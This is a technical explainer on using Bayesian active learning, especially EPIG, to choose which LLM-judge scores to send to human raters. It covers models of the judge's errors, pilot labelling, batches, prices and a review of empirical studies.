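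These variances also determine EPIG. By the Gaussian formula, the first label gives 0.21 bits of information about the label of another pharmacist answer. Once raters have graded four answers, a fifth label gives only 0.02 bits.

The slice model is easy to read and has few parameters, but somebody has to define the slices. A Gaussian process on the residual avoids this by using text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts lie close together. If e(x) is the embedding of answer x, a common choice for the covariance of two residuals is

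k(x, x′) = v exp(−‖e(x) − e(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²),

where v is the variance of the shared error and ℓ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The slice model is the special case in which the covariance is constant within a slice and zero between slices. The company can also add the two covariances, so that an answer learns from its neighbours and from its slice.

There is some support for combining named features with embeddings. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies judges that compare answers and treats each bias as a calibration error on an identifiable group. Its correction provably limits the bias on every group whose errors follow a given representation of the text, and adding explicit groups reduces the remaining bias further. Maia Polo and colleagues, however, see no clear advantage yet in using embeddings to explain the gap between judges and people. A company with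 200 labels should probably start with a few named features, such as length and the pharmacist referral, and add embeddings only if they improve predictions of held-out human labels.

### Overall offset and slope

A residual prior with mean zero assumes that the judge is unbiased on average. If the judge is 0.7 points too generous everywhere, the slice model estimates that offset separately in each slice. A slice without human labels keeps a correction of zero, and its scores stay 0.7 points too high. The same happens in a Gaussian process, where the expected residual returns to zero far from any labelled answer.

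An overall offset α, shared by all answers, fixes this. A slope β allows the error to depend on the judge's score. On a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint, the model becomes

y(x) = 3 + α + β(j(x) − 3) + b(slice of x) + d(x) + ε.

With α = 0 and β = 1, this model reduces to the earlier one. A judge that scores nearly every answer between 2.5 and 3.5 when people use the whole scale needs a slope above 1. A judge whose scores have a normal spread but are only loosely related to human scores needs a slope below 1. Both terms have precedents in engineering. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave their discrepancy a linear mean, and Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, writes Kennedy and O'Hagan's model with an unknown multiplier on the simulator's output.

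Fixing the slope at 1 can make the corrected scores less accurate than predictions that ignore the judge. Cong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.37 between their judges' estimates of summary quality and people's. If both sets of estimates have variance 1, using the judge's estimate with a slope of 1 leaves an error variance of 1.26. Ignoring the judge and predicting the average for every summary leaves 1.00, and using the judge with a slope of 0.37 leaves 0.86. When the variances are equal, a slope of 1 is better than ignoring the judge only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

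*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) fits a straight line of this kind for each rubric. The prior means are 0 for the offset and 1 for the slope, which correspond to an accurate judge. The prior standard deviations are 2, wide enough for the labels to shift the estimates easily. A second layer treats the offsets and slopes of different rubrics as draws from common distributions. The estimate for a rubric with only five labels then comes mostly from the other rubrics, much as the estimate for a slice with few labels stays close to the overall offset.

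A straight line needs few labels, and Morandi estimates that it barely improves after the first 30 to 50. In a test with a judge that was 0.71 points too generous on average, 100 labels brought the corrected mean to within 0.08 points of the reference. With 1,500 labels, a flexible neural network reached an average error of 0.32 points per answer, against 0.36 for the line, because it could fit a curve that Morandi had built into the judge's errors. The judge was synthetic and the reference scores came from GPT-4, so the exact numbers may differ for real judges and human raters. Still, a company with 200 labels can expect to estimate the offset and slope fairly early and use the rest on slices.

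Uncertainty about the slope also changes which answers are worth grading. If the slope is fixed, the judge's scores do not appear in the Gaussian EPIG formula, because they shift the expected labels but not their variances or correlations. If the slope has variance v_β, it adds v_β(j(x) − 3)(j(x′) − 3) to the covariance between two labels. A label on an answer the judge scored 5 then helps predict labels on answers scored 1 or 5, but a label on an answer scored 3 contributes nothing to the estimate of the slope.

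Some correction methods give no such covariances. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fits a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, to labelled examples, then maps the result onto the distribution of human scores to produce one corrected score per text. To use EPIG, the company would need the Bayesian version of the regression, which puts a normal prior on the coefficients and keeps their posterior uncertainty.

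### Verdicts in classes

Addition makes little sense when the verdicts are classes. Suppose raters call each answer correct, incomplete or harmful, and the judge predicts that 70% of raters would choose "correct", 20% "incomplete" and 10% "harmful". Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, uses these predictions as the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. Let q be the judge's prediction, p the true shares among raters, λ the trust in the judge, and c the counts of human labels that the answer has received. Then

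p ~ Dirichlet(λq), and after the labels p ~ Dirichlet(λq + c).

The trust λ is measured in human labels. If λ is 5, the judge's prediction counts as much as five human labels, split 3.5, 1 and 0.5 across the three possible labels. If one rater chooses "incomplete", the second number rises to 2, and dividing by the new total of 6 gives a prediction of about (0.58, 0.33, 0.08). The same label would move the prediction only to (0.69, 0.22, 0.10) with a trust of 50, and to (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) with a trust of 1.

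Trust determines how much of the model's uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric. The prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 1.16 bits at any level of trust. With a trust of 5, 0.93 bits of this are aleatoric and 0.23 bits are epistemic. With a trust of 50, the epistemic part is 0.03 bits.

Lail lets the trust vary between answers by making log λ a linear function of a few features, including the distance to labelled answers, the judge's stated confidence, and how much its prediction changes when someone rephrases the prompt. In Lail's experiments, the fitted trust was about five labels on a set of sentence pairs, and the judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

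This model has a serious limitation for EPIG. It never corrects the judge's prediction for an answer without labels. A label on one pharmacist answer directly updates only that answer's class probabilities, and can influence the other 399 answers only through the few coefficients that set the trust. Ranking answers by epistemic uncertainty under this model is therefore a form of BALD, applied to each answer separately.

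The company could share labels between answers by keeping one Dirichlet distribution for each combination of slice and judge verdict. If the distribution for pharmacist answers that the judge called correct started at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with a trust of 5, one "incomplete" label would move the prediction for all of them to (0.58, 0.33, 0.08). The drawback is that the model treats all answers in the group as alike. Lail did not test this variant, but it follows from the same update and produces correlations that EPIG can use.

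### Shifts on the log-odds scale

Scores on a short scale have ends. If the judge gives an answer a 4 and similar answers have residuals of +2, the additive model predicts a 6 on a scale that stops at 5. A shift in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), avoids this. For a yes-or-no verdict, the model is

log-odds(human says yes) = log-odds(judge says yes) + α + b(slice of x).

A total shift of −1 lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, one of 90% to 77%, and one of 99% to 97%. The corrected probability stays between 0 and 1, and the same slice offset has less effect when the judge is nearly certain about an answer.

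Maia Polo and colleagues extend this idea to ordered grades. They assume that each answer has a hidden human score z_human and that the chance of a grade no higher than k is σ(t_k − z_human). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability, and the cutoffs t_k mark the boundaries between grades. The judge has its own cutoffs and its own hidden score,

z_judge(x) = w z_human(x) + γ·f(x),

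where w is a slope, f(x) is a list of features such as length, and γ contains one coefficient for each feature. A positive coefficient means that the feature raises the judge's score relative to people's.

Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model to ordinary human labels, without observing z_human. They first compute z_judge from the probabilities that the judge assigns to each grade, which they either read directly from the judge model or estimate from 50 runs in which the judge reasons before grading. They add a small constant to each probability so that none is exactly zero. Rearranging the equation gives z_human = (z_judge − γ·f(x))/w, and a standard ordered logistic regression of the human labels on z_judge and the features estimates w, γ and the human cutoffs.

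They tested the method with 20 to 320 human labels on two collections of chatbot answers. Even without features, it beat the judges' raw probabilities on accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy loss. It never did worse than an ordinary logistic regression on those probabilities, and on one collection it did clearly better. The largest improvements came from the slope and cutoffs rather than the features, which is another reason to correct the overall scale before modelling slices.

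The ordinal model suits a 1-to-5 scale better than the Gaussian model, especially if many answers receive a 1 or a 5. But it has no exact formula for EPIG. Maia Polo and colleagues fit it by maximum likelihood, with error estimates that hold for large samples. To select labels with it, the company would put normal priors on the coefficients and offsets, draw K settings from the posterior, and use the sampling estimate of EPIG. The Gaussian model is a reasonable shortcut when most scores lie well inside the scale.

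### Setting the variances with a random pilot

The variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in the slice example were assumptions. To estimate them, the company can first have humans grade a pilot, a small batch of answers drawn at random from the pool. It then finds the variances that make the observed residuals most probable, usually with a weak prior that rules out absurd values.

Suppose the pilot contains 50 answers, each with one human label. If residuals have a total variance of 2, the pilot estimates the overall offset with a standard error of 0.2 points. Its estimate for any one slice is much less precise, since it will include only about two pharmacist answers, for example. Pooling the slices helps somewhat. With 25 slices, two answers from each and a true offset variance of 1, the estimate of that variance has a standard error of about 0.46. The company should therefore keep some uncertainty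 about the variances and update them as labels arrive.

Some answers in the pilot need more than one rater. When two raters grade the same answer, half the average squared difference between their grades estimates the variance of the noise ε. With only one grade per answer, the slice model can't separate the answer's contribution to an unusual residual from the rater's. That separation matters for estimating the graded answer's own score and for deciding whether to buy a second grade. It hardly matters for predicting labels on other answers, because the correlation depends only on the sum of the two variances. Lail divides rater noise into one person's inconsistency and lasting disagreement between people, but both are aleatoric, so the model needs only their total.

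Estimating the trust λ in Lail's Dirichlet model requires more than one human label on the same answer. The probability of the first label equals the judge's prediction whatever the value of λ, so single labels carry no information about it. The evidence comes from how often raters agree with each other. If the judge predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for many answers, two raters should choose the same class 62% of the time when λ is 5 and 55% of the time when λ is 50. Raters who agree more often than the judge's predictions imply can see something in the individual answers that the judge misses.

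The pilot should be random because the company doesn't yet know where the judge errs. Morandi warns that labels drawn mostly from one end of the judge's scale bias the slope. When answers are selected on the judge's score alone, this happens only if the true relationship curves, because the fitted line then follows the end with the most labels. A pilot of answers that looked suspicious to staff would be worse. Large errors would be more common in it than in the pool, so the model would start with an offset and variances that are too large.

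### Why the judge's own verdicts are not enough

A company might hope to avoid human labels by collecting more verdicts from the judge and estimating its biases from those. Xu and colleagues prove that this fails for judges that compare pairs of answers. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b is

σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ),

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the answer it sees first. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged.

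Suppose a terse answer has quality 1.5, an elaborate one has quality 1, and the judge's bias towards elaboration is 1. Ignoring order, the elaborate answer leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of comparisons. A judge with no such bias would produce the same 62% if the elaborate answer had quality 2. The terse answer is better in the first case and the elaborate one in the second, but we cannot tell which case is real, however many comparisons the judge makes. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. The best fit was equally good for every value of c they tried, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

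Scores have the same problem. If the human score and the residual of every pharmacist answer were both half a point higher, the judge's scores would not change.

Software that fits such a model still returns an estimate of c, but the prior determines that estimate. The usual prior treats quality as unrelated to elaboration, so the model attributes any apparent quality that correlates with elaboration to taste. When elaborate answers really are better, the correction removes real quality. On a set of news summaries where length correlated with human scores, the ranking recovered 52% of the best summaries without the correction and 43% with it.

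A few trusted labels can test that assumption. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more comparisons, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials. However, when the correction would have helped, it passed in only 34% of trials with ten comparisons and 59% with 40.

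Another way to estimate c is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Because both versions have the same quality, the comparison directly measures the judge's preference for elaboration. It doesn't identify the residual, because people may share that preference. Where people like length even more than the judges do, as in Maia Polo and colleagues' data, subtracting the judges' preference for it widens the gap, which only human labels can reveal.

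The preference for the first answer is easier to remove, since the company can swap the order. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a constant order effect enters the log-odds with opposite signs in the two orders. If an answer wins 80% of the time when shown first and 60% when shown second, averaging the log-odds cancels the effect and gives 71%. The paper also shows that raters should be allowed to declare a tie, because if forced choices split 60–40, the true shares could be 60–40 with no ties or 30–20 with 50% ties.

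Human labels don't determine every part of the model either. Adding 0.3 to the overall offset and subtracting 0.3 from every slice offset leaves all predictions the same, so only the prior determines how much of the error is general. Engineers face the same problem with the Kennedy–O'Hagan model. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), the simulator's estimated settings are sure to approach their true values only if there is no discrepancy, or if it averages zero and is independent of those settings. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) finds the model's predictions more robust than its estimates of the settings. EPIG needs only the predictions, so the company can choose which outputs to label without knowing how the error divides between the offsets. However, it shouldn't publish a fitted offset as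 a measurement of the judge's bias.

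## Choosing which outputs to send to raters, step by step

### Residuals and human scores give the same ranking

The company wants to predict human scores, but its model describes residuals. It can compute EPIG on either and get the same number, because the judge's scores are already on file. If the judge gave an answer a 4, the human scores 1 to 5 correspond one to one with residuals from −3 to +1. A human score of 2 and a residual of −2 are the same event, with the same probability. This is also true of the target output, so every pair of human scores has the same joint probability as the matching pair of residuals. Mutual information depends only on these probabilities. With r for the residual and j for the judge's score,

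I(y; y* | x, x*, j, j*) = I(r; r* | x, x*, j, j*).

Averaging both sides over target outputs gives the same EPIG. The argument also works for continuous scores. Bickford Smith and colleagues write EPIG as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the joint prediction for y and y* is from the product of the separate predictions. Subtracting known numbers from y and y* shifts both distributions by the same amount, so the divergence doesn't change.

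The judge still matters to the selection. A model of human scores that ignored the judge would also be uncertain about quality differences that the judge's scores already capture, and the company would use labels to learn them again. The judge's score can also be a feature in the residual model, as it is when the slope is unknown.

The company has to keep the sign of each residual. If it records only that the judge was two points off, it can't tell whether similar answers deserve higher or lower scores. It should also store a single judge score for each answer, or a single average over several runs, and use it throughout. Otherwise, rerunning the judge would change residuals that the model has already learned from.

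### The selection loop

Bickford Smith and colleagues describe active learning as a cycle of selecting an input, getting its label and updating the model. For residuals, the cycle has six steps:

1. Fit the residual model to the human labels collected so far. In the first round, these come from the random pilot.
2. Draw a sample of outputs from the target distribution, and use the same sample for every candidate in the round.
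3. Compute EPIG for each answer in the pool that has no human label.
4. Pick the answer with the highest EPIG, and break ties at random.
5. Send it to a rater without showing the judge's score, which might influence the rater.
6. Subtract the judge's score from the human label, add the residual to the data, and return to step 1 until the money runs out.

The size of the sample in step 2 affects how accurately EPIG is estimated for small slices. A slice that makes up 5% of the target distribution supplies about 12 or 13 of 250 sampled outputs, give or take three or four, so the estimated EPIG of its answers is off by more than a quarter in a typical round. If the company knows the slices and their shares, it can avoid this error by computing EPIG once per slice and weighting by the exact shares.

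### An example with three slices

Suppose the 10,000 answers fall into three slices: 8,000 routine answers (A), 1,500 about drug interactions (B) and 500 about doses for children (C). The target distribution matches the pool. Each residual is a slice offset plus independent noise with a variance of 1, which covers both the peculiarities of single answers and disagreement among raters. The company trusts the judge on routine answers but not on children's doses, so it gives the offsets standard deviations of 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.5 for C (variances of 0.09, 0.64 and 2.25).

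If an offset starts with variance v, then after n labels from its slice the variance is

vₙ = v / (1 + nv).

Two labels from the same slice have a correlation of ρ = vₙ/(vₙ + 1), and labels from different slices have none. A random target output falls in a slice with probability w, the slice's share. By the Gaussian formula, the EPIG of any answer in the slice is therefore

EPIG = w × [−½ ln(1 − ρ²)].

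Using natural logarithms gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For slice C in the first round, ρ is 2.25/3.25, or 0.692, and the bracketed term is 0.326. Multiplying that by the slice's share, 0.05, gives an EPIG of 0.0163 nats. For slice B, ρ is 0.390, the bracketed term is 0.083 and EPIG is 0.0124. Slice A has a share of 80%, but its EPIG is just 0.0027 because its ρ is only 0.083.

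The first label therefore goes to slice C. It reduces the variance of C's offset from 2.25 to 0.69 and the EPIG of another C answer to 0.0046, so the second label goes to slice B. The first six rounds are:

| Round | EPIG of A | EPIG of B | EPIG of C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0124 | 0.0163 | C |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.0124 | 0.0046 | B |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0062 | 0.0046 | B |
| 4 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 0.0046 | C |
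| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 0.0022 | B |
| 6 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | A |

In the first round, C leads B by so little that sampling error could reverse their order. If we estimated the shares from 250 random target outputs instead of using the exact shares, B would come first in about one sample in five.

If the company wanted to learn the offsets themselves, it would use EIG on the parameters, which here is ½ ln(1 + vₙ). The first-round values are 0.043 nats for A, 0.247 for B and 0.589 for C. After one label from C, a second still has an EIG of 0.263 nats, slightly more than the first label from B, so this rule chooses C twice.

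To estimate the pool's average score, the company would pick the label that most reduces the variance of that average. In a large pool the noise in single answers averages out, so the average residual is 0.8 times A's offset plus 0.15 times B's plus 0.05 times C's. The variance of this average starts at 0.078. One label from a slice reduces that variance by w²vₙ²/(1 + vₙ), where w is the slice's share of the pool. The first label would come from B, because the reduction is 0.0056 for B, 0.0048 for A and 0.0039 for C. A second label from B would reduce the variance by only 0.0025, so the next would come from A.

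Running each rule for 200 labels gives very different splits:

| Rule | First two picks | Labels from A | Labels from B | Labels from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIG on the offsets | C, C | 60 | 69 | 71 |
| EPIG | C, B | 116 | 53 | 31 |
| Variance of the pool's average | B, A | 160 | 30 | 10 |

The rules give different weight to a slice's size. EIG on the offsets doesn't account for size, so C's 500 answers count as much as A's 8,000, and the three slices end up with similar numbers of labels. EPIG multiplies the gain by the slice's share of the answers, which spreads labels roughly in proportion to the square root of the share once the offsets are fairly well known. The variance of the average weights each offset's variance by the square of the slice's share, so labels end up in proportion to the shares themselves, as they would on average under random selection.

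The older rule related to EPIG minimizes the average variance, which is easy to confuse with the variance of the average. The older rule counts the share only once, and in this example it picks C and then B, as EPIG does.

In the model, EPIG helps most when there are few labels. Averaged over all answers, the variance of the slice offset starts at 0.28. Ten labels chosen by EPIG reduce it to 0.10, while ten random labels reduce it to about 0.18. After 200 labels the figures are 0.011 and about 0.015, a difference that would hardly matter in practice. The choice of rule matters more for a company with 25 slices and 200 labels, which has only eight labels per slice. These figures assume the variances are right.

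The plain average of the labels chosen by EPIG is a poor estimate of the chatbot's average score, because 31 of the 200 labels come from a slice with 5% of the answers. Correcting for this requires known selection probabilities, and always picking the answer with the highest EPIG score doesn't provide them.

### Why discovered bias may not change the picks

The table of six rounds contains no human scores because, as Hvarfner and colleagues pointed out, Gaussian EPIG with a fixed model doesn't depend on them. The second label goes to B whether the first rater scores the C answer three points above the judge or agrees with the judge exactly.

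This is easy to miss because the loop appears to respond to the raters' grades. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, call such rules open-loop. With fixed settings, EIG on the parameters and the average-variance rule are also open-loop.

Re-estimating the variances makes the choice of outputs depend on the labels' values. Suppose the company has four labels from slice A, and their residuals average +1.2. With the offset's standard deviation fixed at 0.3, the model treats most of this as noise. It raises scores in the slice by only 0.32 points, and a fifth label has an EPIG of 0.0015. But the average of four residuals has a noise variance of only 0.25, so the offset variance that makes +1.2 most probable is 1.2² − 0.25 = 1.19. With that variance, the correction rises to 0.99 points and the EPIG of a fifth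 label to 0.0119, nearly eight times as much. Slice A, which the company thought was safe, now gets more labels. With only four labels, it is sensible to put a prior on the variance, which would make the jump smaller.

The selection depends on which variances the company re-estimates. Jarl and colleagues measured smooth functions on a sphere and refitted the model's lengthscale, the distance over which similarity fades, after every measurement. This didn't improve the selection, because one lengthscale for the whole sphere can't represent that some regions need closer study than others. Without refitting, EPIG did no better than farthest-point sampling, which picks the point farthest from all earlier ones. This suggests that the company should give each slice its own variance. If it re-estimates a single variance for all slices, a surprise in A raises the uncertainty in every slice and so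 has less effect on the order.

Jarl and colleagues' remedy is to take more measurements where the fitted function changes quickly. On their simplest target, this reduced the error accumulated over 100 rounds by 31% compared with farthest-point sampling. The gain fell to 12% when they added one dimension to the sphere, and in a six-dimensional test, combining the method with their other correction gave almost no further improvement. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the method seems unlikely to help much with them.

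In models that aren't Gaussian, the picks can depend on the labels even if the company re-estimates nothing. On the pharmacist slice, where the judge is either sound or broken, the first label gives 0.054 bits of information about the label on another answer. A second label gives 0.053 bits if the first rater agrees with the judge, but only 0.011 bits if the first rater contradicts it. Finding an error makes further labels from this slice less useful because the model then gives an 86% probability that the judge is broken there. EPIG favours slices where the next label would still change the predictions, which aren't necessarily the slices where it has found errors.

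How much the company can gain from choosing answers one at a time therefore depends on what it doesn't yet know about the model. In *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, Krause and Guestrin bounded the advantage of sequential selection over a plan fixed in advance. Their method starts with an exploration phase, which reduces uncertainty about the model's settings, then selects near-optimally once those settings are approximately known. The random pilot is a simple exploration phase.

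### Sending answers in batches

Raters usually work through a list, so the company has to choose perhaps ten or fifty answers at once. If it scored every answer once and took the top ten, all ten would come from C in the three-slice example, because every C answer ties for the highest first-round EPIG, 0.0163.

The ten labels in that batch together give 0.027 nats of information about a random target label, far less than ten times 0.0163, because after the first few there is little left to learn about C's offset. Ten random answers would give more, about 0.035 nats on average, even though every answer in the batch has the highest score. Picking one answer at a time and updating the variances after each pick selects three answers from A, four from B and three from C, which together give 0.055 nats.

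Greedy selection, which picks one answer at a time, doesn't require waiting for raters if the model is Gaussian with fixed variance parameters. The company picks an answer, updates the predictive variances as if its label had arrived, and picks the next. This gives the same batch as sequential labelling. If the company re-estimates the variance parameters from the labels, batching has a drawback, because surprising labels can't affect the selection until the batch comes back. The company could send smaller batches at first, while these parameters are still uncertain, and larger ones later.

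Greedy selection finds the best possible batch in the slice example, because each further label from a slice gains less than the one before and different slices don't interact. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* explains that EIG on the parameters is submodular, meaning that a label never becomes more valuable because of others in the batch. A greedy batch then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. EPIG usually isn't submodular, so greedy selection has no such guarantee. Suppose a rater of unknown strictness grades an answer whose true score the company already knows. This label alone provides no information about slice C, but if the same rater also grades a C answer, the first label helps separate the judge's error from the rater's strictness. A greedy method could miss this pair. Kirsch and colleagues nevertheless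 used greedy selection with EPIG and saw no loss of performance compared with BALD.

Batches are harder to compute when labels come from a list of scores. With five possible scores, an exact calculation for ten answers and one target output must cover 5¹¹ combinations, about 49 million, and must be repeated for every target output. Kirsch and colleagues list several ways to avoid this calculation, including drawing the batch at random, with higher probabilities for answers with higher EPIG scores, so that near-duplicates don't fill it. *Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2023) selects batches by the joint information in the model's predictions, which accounts for correlations between picks, and notes that the same approach can be applied to EPIG.

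Redundancy also causes problems when collecting human preferences. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting labels for models that predict which of two answers people prefer. An earlier attempt to use BALD for this did no better than random selection, which Melo and colleagues attribute to poor uncertainty estimates and batches full of similar items. They keep each item's BALD score fixed within a batch but add a term that is high when the item's prompt lies in a thinly covered part of the embedding space. They update this term after every pick by counting neighbours, which takes little computation.

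Their method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles from outside the training data. This shows that a diversity term that takes little compute can make an otherwise poor batch rule effective, though their models began without a judge's scores and used thousands of labels. A company with an embedding model could add the same kind of term to EPIG if exact batch calculations take too long.

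### Prices and second ratings

If labels differ in price, the company should compare the gain per unit of money. Suppose a children's pharmacist has to grade the answers in slice C at four times the usual rate. Dividing C's first-round EPIG of 0.0163 by 4 gives 0.0041, which is below B's 0.0124. The first two labels now go to B, and the third goes to C. C would get the first label only if its labels cost less than about 1.3 times what B's cost.

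The judge's price doesn't affect this choice, because the company has already paid for all 10,000 scores. The price does matter when the company is still deciding how many outputs to generate and score. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies that problem for estimating an average when the outputs sent to people are chosen at random. The best share to send there depends on the ratio of the judge's price to the human raters' price, and on how the judge's mean squared error compares with the variance of human scores.

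The company can also buy a second rating of an answer that already has one. Suppose half of the noise variance of 1 comes from the answer's peculiarities and half from the rater. The average of two ratings of one answer then has a noise variance of 0.5 + 0.5/2, or 0.75, as a measure of the slice offset. The average of single ratings of two different answers has a noise variance of 0.5, because the peculiarities average out too. After the first label from C, rating a new C answer has an EPIG of 0.0046 and rating the same answer again has an EPIG of 0.0020, so the second rating is the better buy only if it costs less than 44% as much.

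Under these assumptions, rating a new answer is never worse for predicting other outputs than rating the same answer twice at the same price. The two options would be equally useful if answers in a slice had no peculiarities. A second rating also improves the corrected score of the answer itself, but that answer is only one of 10,000 in the target distribution. Even a first label on a C answer adds only about 0.00006 nats through that answer's own score.

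Second ratings are more useful for measuring how much raters disagree, which the company needs to know to set the variances. Hvarfner and colleagues note that BALD may select the same point repeatedly when the noise variance is uncertain. Second ratings also help when the company cares about the spread of human opinion as well as the average. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) resampled raters and items from two datasets of safety and toxicity ratings to find how many of each an evaluation needs for a statistically significant result. Adding ratings per item was an efficient way to reach significance with metrics sensitive to the whole distribution of responses. The comparison of 0.0046 with 0.0020 concerns predictions of single labels, so a company that wants to know whether an answer divides its readers should not rely on it.

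### Why uncertainty and stated confidence are different rules

Many companies would first send raters the answers on which the judge reports the least confidence. This is simple and needs no residual model, but it doesn't approximate EPIG, because confidence in one verdict doesn't show how many other answers share the same error or whether the target distribution contains any of them. The stated confidence also comes from the judge whose mistakes the company is trying to find. If the judge confidently marks down every answer that refers the patient to a pharmacist, a rule based on low confidence will leave those 400 answers until last. Stated confidence was a poor guide to errors in Lail's experiments, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

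The company can still use stated confidence as a feature in the residual model. The model then learns from the human labels whether low confidence goes with larger residuals, and EPIG uses that relationship only as far as the data support it.

Uncertainty sampling ranks outputs by total entropy, which includes rater disagreement as well as reducible uncertainty. In the three-slice example, it picks slice C twice, as EIG on the offsets does, because the noise is the same in every slice. If raters disagreed enough about the routine answers in slice A to raise the noise variance there to 4, uncertainty sampling would pick A for every label, even though A's EPIG would fall from 0.0027 to 0.0002 nats.

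Even with constant noise, this rule favours unusual outputs, as BALD does. Jarl and colleagues tested this on square and cubic domains, where points near the edge have fewer neighbours and so remain more uncertain. The most-uncertain rule placed 56% to 58% of its points close to an edge in two dimensions and 84% to 99% close to a face in three, compared with 20% and 27% for an evenly spread design. EPIG largely avoided the problem, because a point at the edge helps to predict fewer other points, but it took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per round as the correction that Jarl and colleagues calculated in advance. For 10,000 answers and a Gaussian model, EPIG's computing time is still small compared with the raters' time.

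## What tests of information-based selection have found

The gains in the three-slice example assume that the model is right. No published study appears to have tested EPIG on the gap between a real LLM judge and human raters. Among the closest experiments, one used EPIG to choose work for human experts, but its automated scorer was a chemistry model. Another used BALD, not EPIG, to choose which of a judge's predictions people should check. Others chose comparisons for the judge to grade, or tried to find the best system rather than produce correct scores.

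*Metric Match* (2026) has a similar purpose. It selects texts for human annotation to study a judge, but it estimates a single number, the strength of the relationship between the judge's scores and people's. A company could know that number precisely and still not know which of its 10,000 scores are wrong.

### EPIG with human experts

Drug designers face a problem similar to the chatbot company's. A program generates new molecules, and a fast predictor scores them for a desired property. Because the program learns to produce molecules with high scores, it drifts towards molecules that the predictor overrates. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) had experts assess some of these molecules and retrained the predictor on the answers. The predictor was a random forest, and each tree served as one parameter setting for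 EPIG. The target distribution was the 1,000 molecules with the highest predicted scores.

Most of the experiments used simulated experts, which were trusted reference models with random noise added. The first task was to generate molecules with a suitable solubility in fat, measured by a score that also penalizes molecules that are hard to make. The second was to generate molecules that bind to DRD2, a dopamine receptor. The third added the goals of general suitability as a drug and low risk to heart rhythm to the second. Each predictor started with about 250 molecules. In the smallest setting, the experts assessed five batches of ten molecules per round, for up to four rounds.

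The table gives the average gap between the predictor and the reference model on the final high-scoring molecules, over ten repetitions with noisy experts. The first row is in units of the solubility score, and the other two are in probabilities.

| Task | No feedback | Random | Highest predicted score | Most uncertain | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 2.15 | 1.91 | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
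| DRD2 alone | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| DRD2 with other goals | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On the solubility task, EPIG beat random selection (p = 0.0002), but two much simpler rules did about as well as EPIG. On the DRD2 tasks, statistical tests found no reliable difference between EPIG and random selection. Random selection also improved on the solubility task when the experts assessed more molecules, which fits the earlier calculation that EPIG helps most when labels are few.

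Nahal and colleagues don't explain why random selection did so well on DRD2. One possible reason is that the DRD2 molecules resembled each other more than the solubility molecules did, so almost any label helped predict the rest. Another is that each batch was the ten molecules with the highest EPIG scores, regardless of overlap between them. In the three-slice example, a batch chosen this way did worse than a random one.

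Three chemists who co-authored the study then replaced the simulated experts on the third task. Each assessed 150 molecules that EPIG had chosen. With their feedback, the gap between predictor and reference fell from 0.42 to 0.25, 0.32 or 0.10, depending on the chemist. No chemist assessed randomly chosen molecules, so the experiment supports expert feedback in general but can't show that EPIG improved it.

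The question's wording may have mattered more than the selection rule. The interface asked the first two chemists how much they would prioritize each molecule, and both judged partly whether it would make a good drug candidate. The researchers instead asked the third chemist, whose feedback produced the gap of 0.10, whether they agreed with the predicted binding. The third chemist also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, so we can't tell how much the new wording contributed, but the second and third chemists' results differ by 0.22, more than those of any two selection rules on either DRD2 task. The company should check that its raters and its judge are grading by the same criterion before it computes EPIG.

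This setup also differs from EPIG on residuals because Nahal and colleagues retrained the predictor itself, whereas the company would leave its judge unchanged and model the judge's errors. The chemists also saw the predicted score before they answered, which may have pulled their answers towards it.

### Ranking answers by what the judge doesn't know

Lail's experiments come close to testing this method. They use an LLM judge, human labels, and the judge's predictions as the prior, weighted by a fitted level of trust. But they rank items by applying BALD to each one separately, so an item's score doesn't count what its label would reveal about other items.

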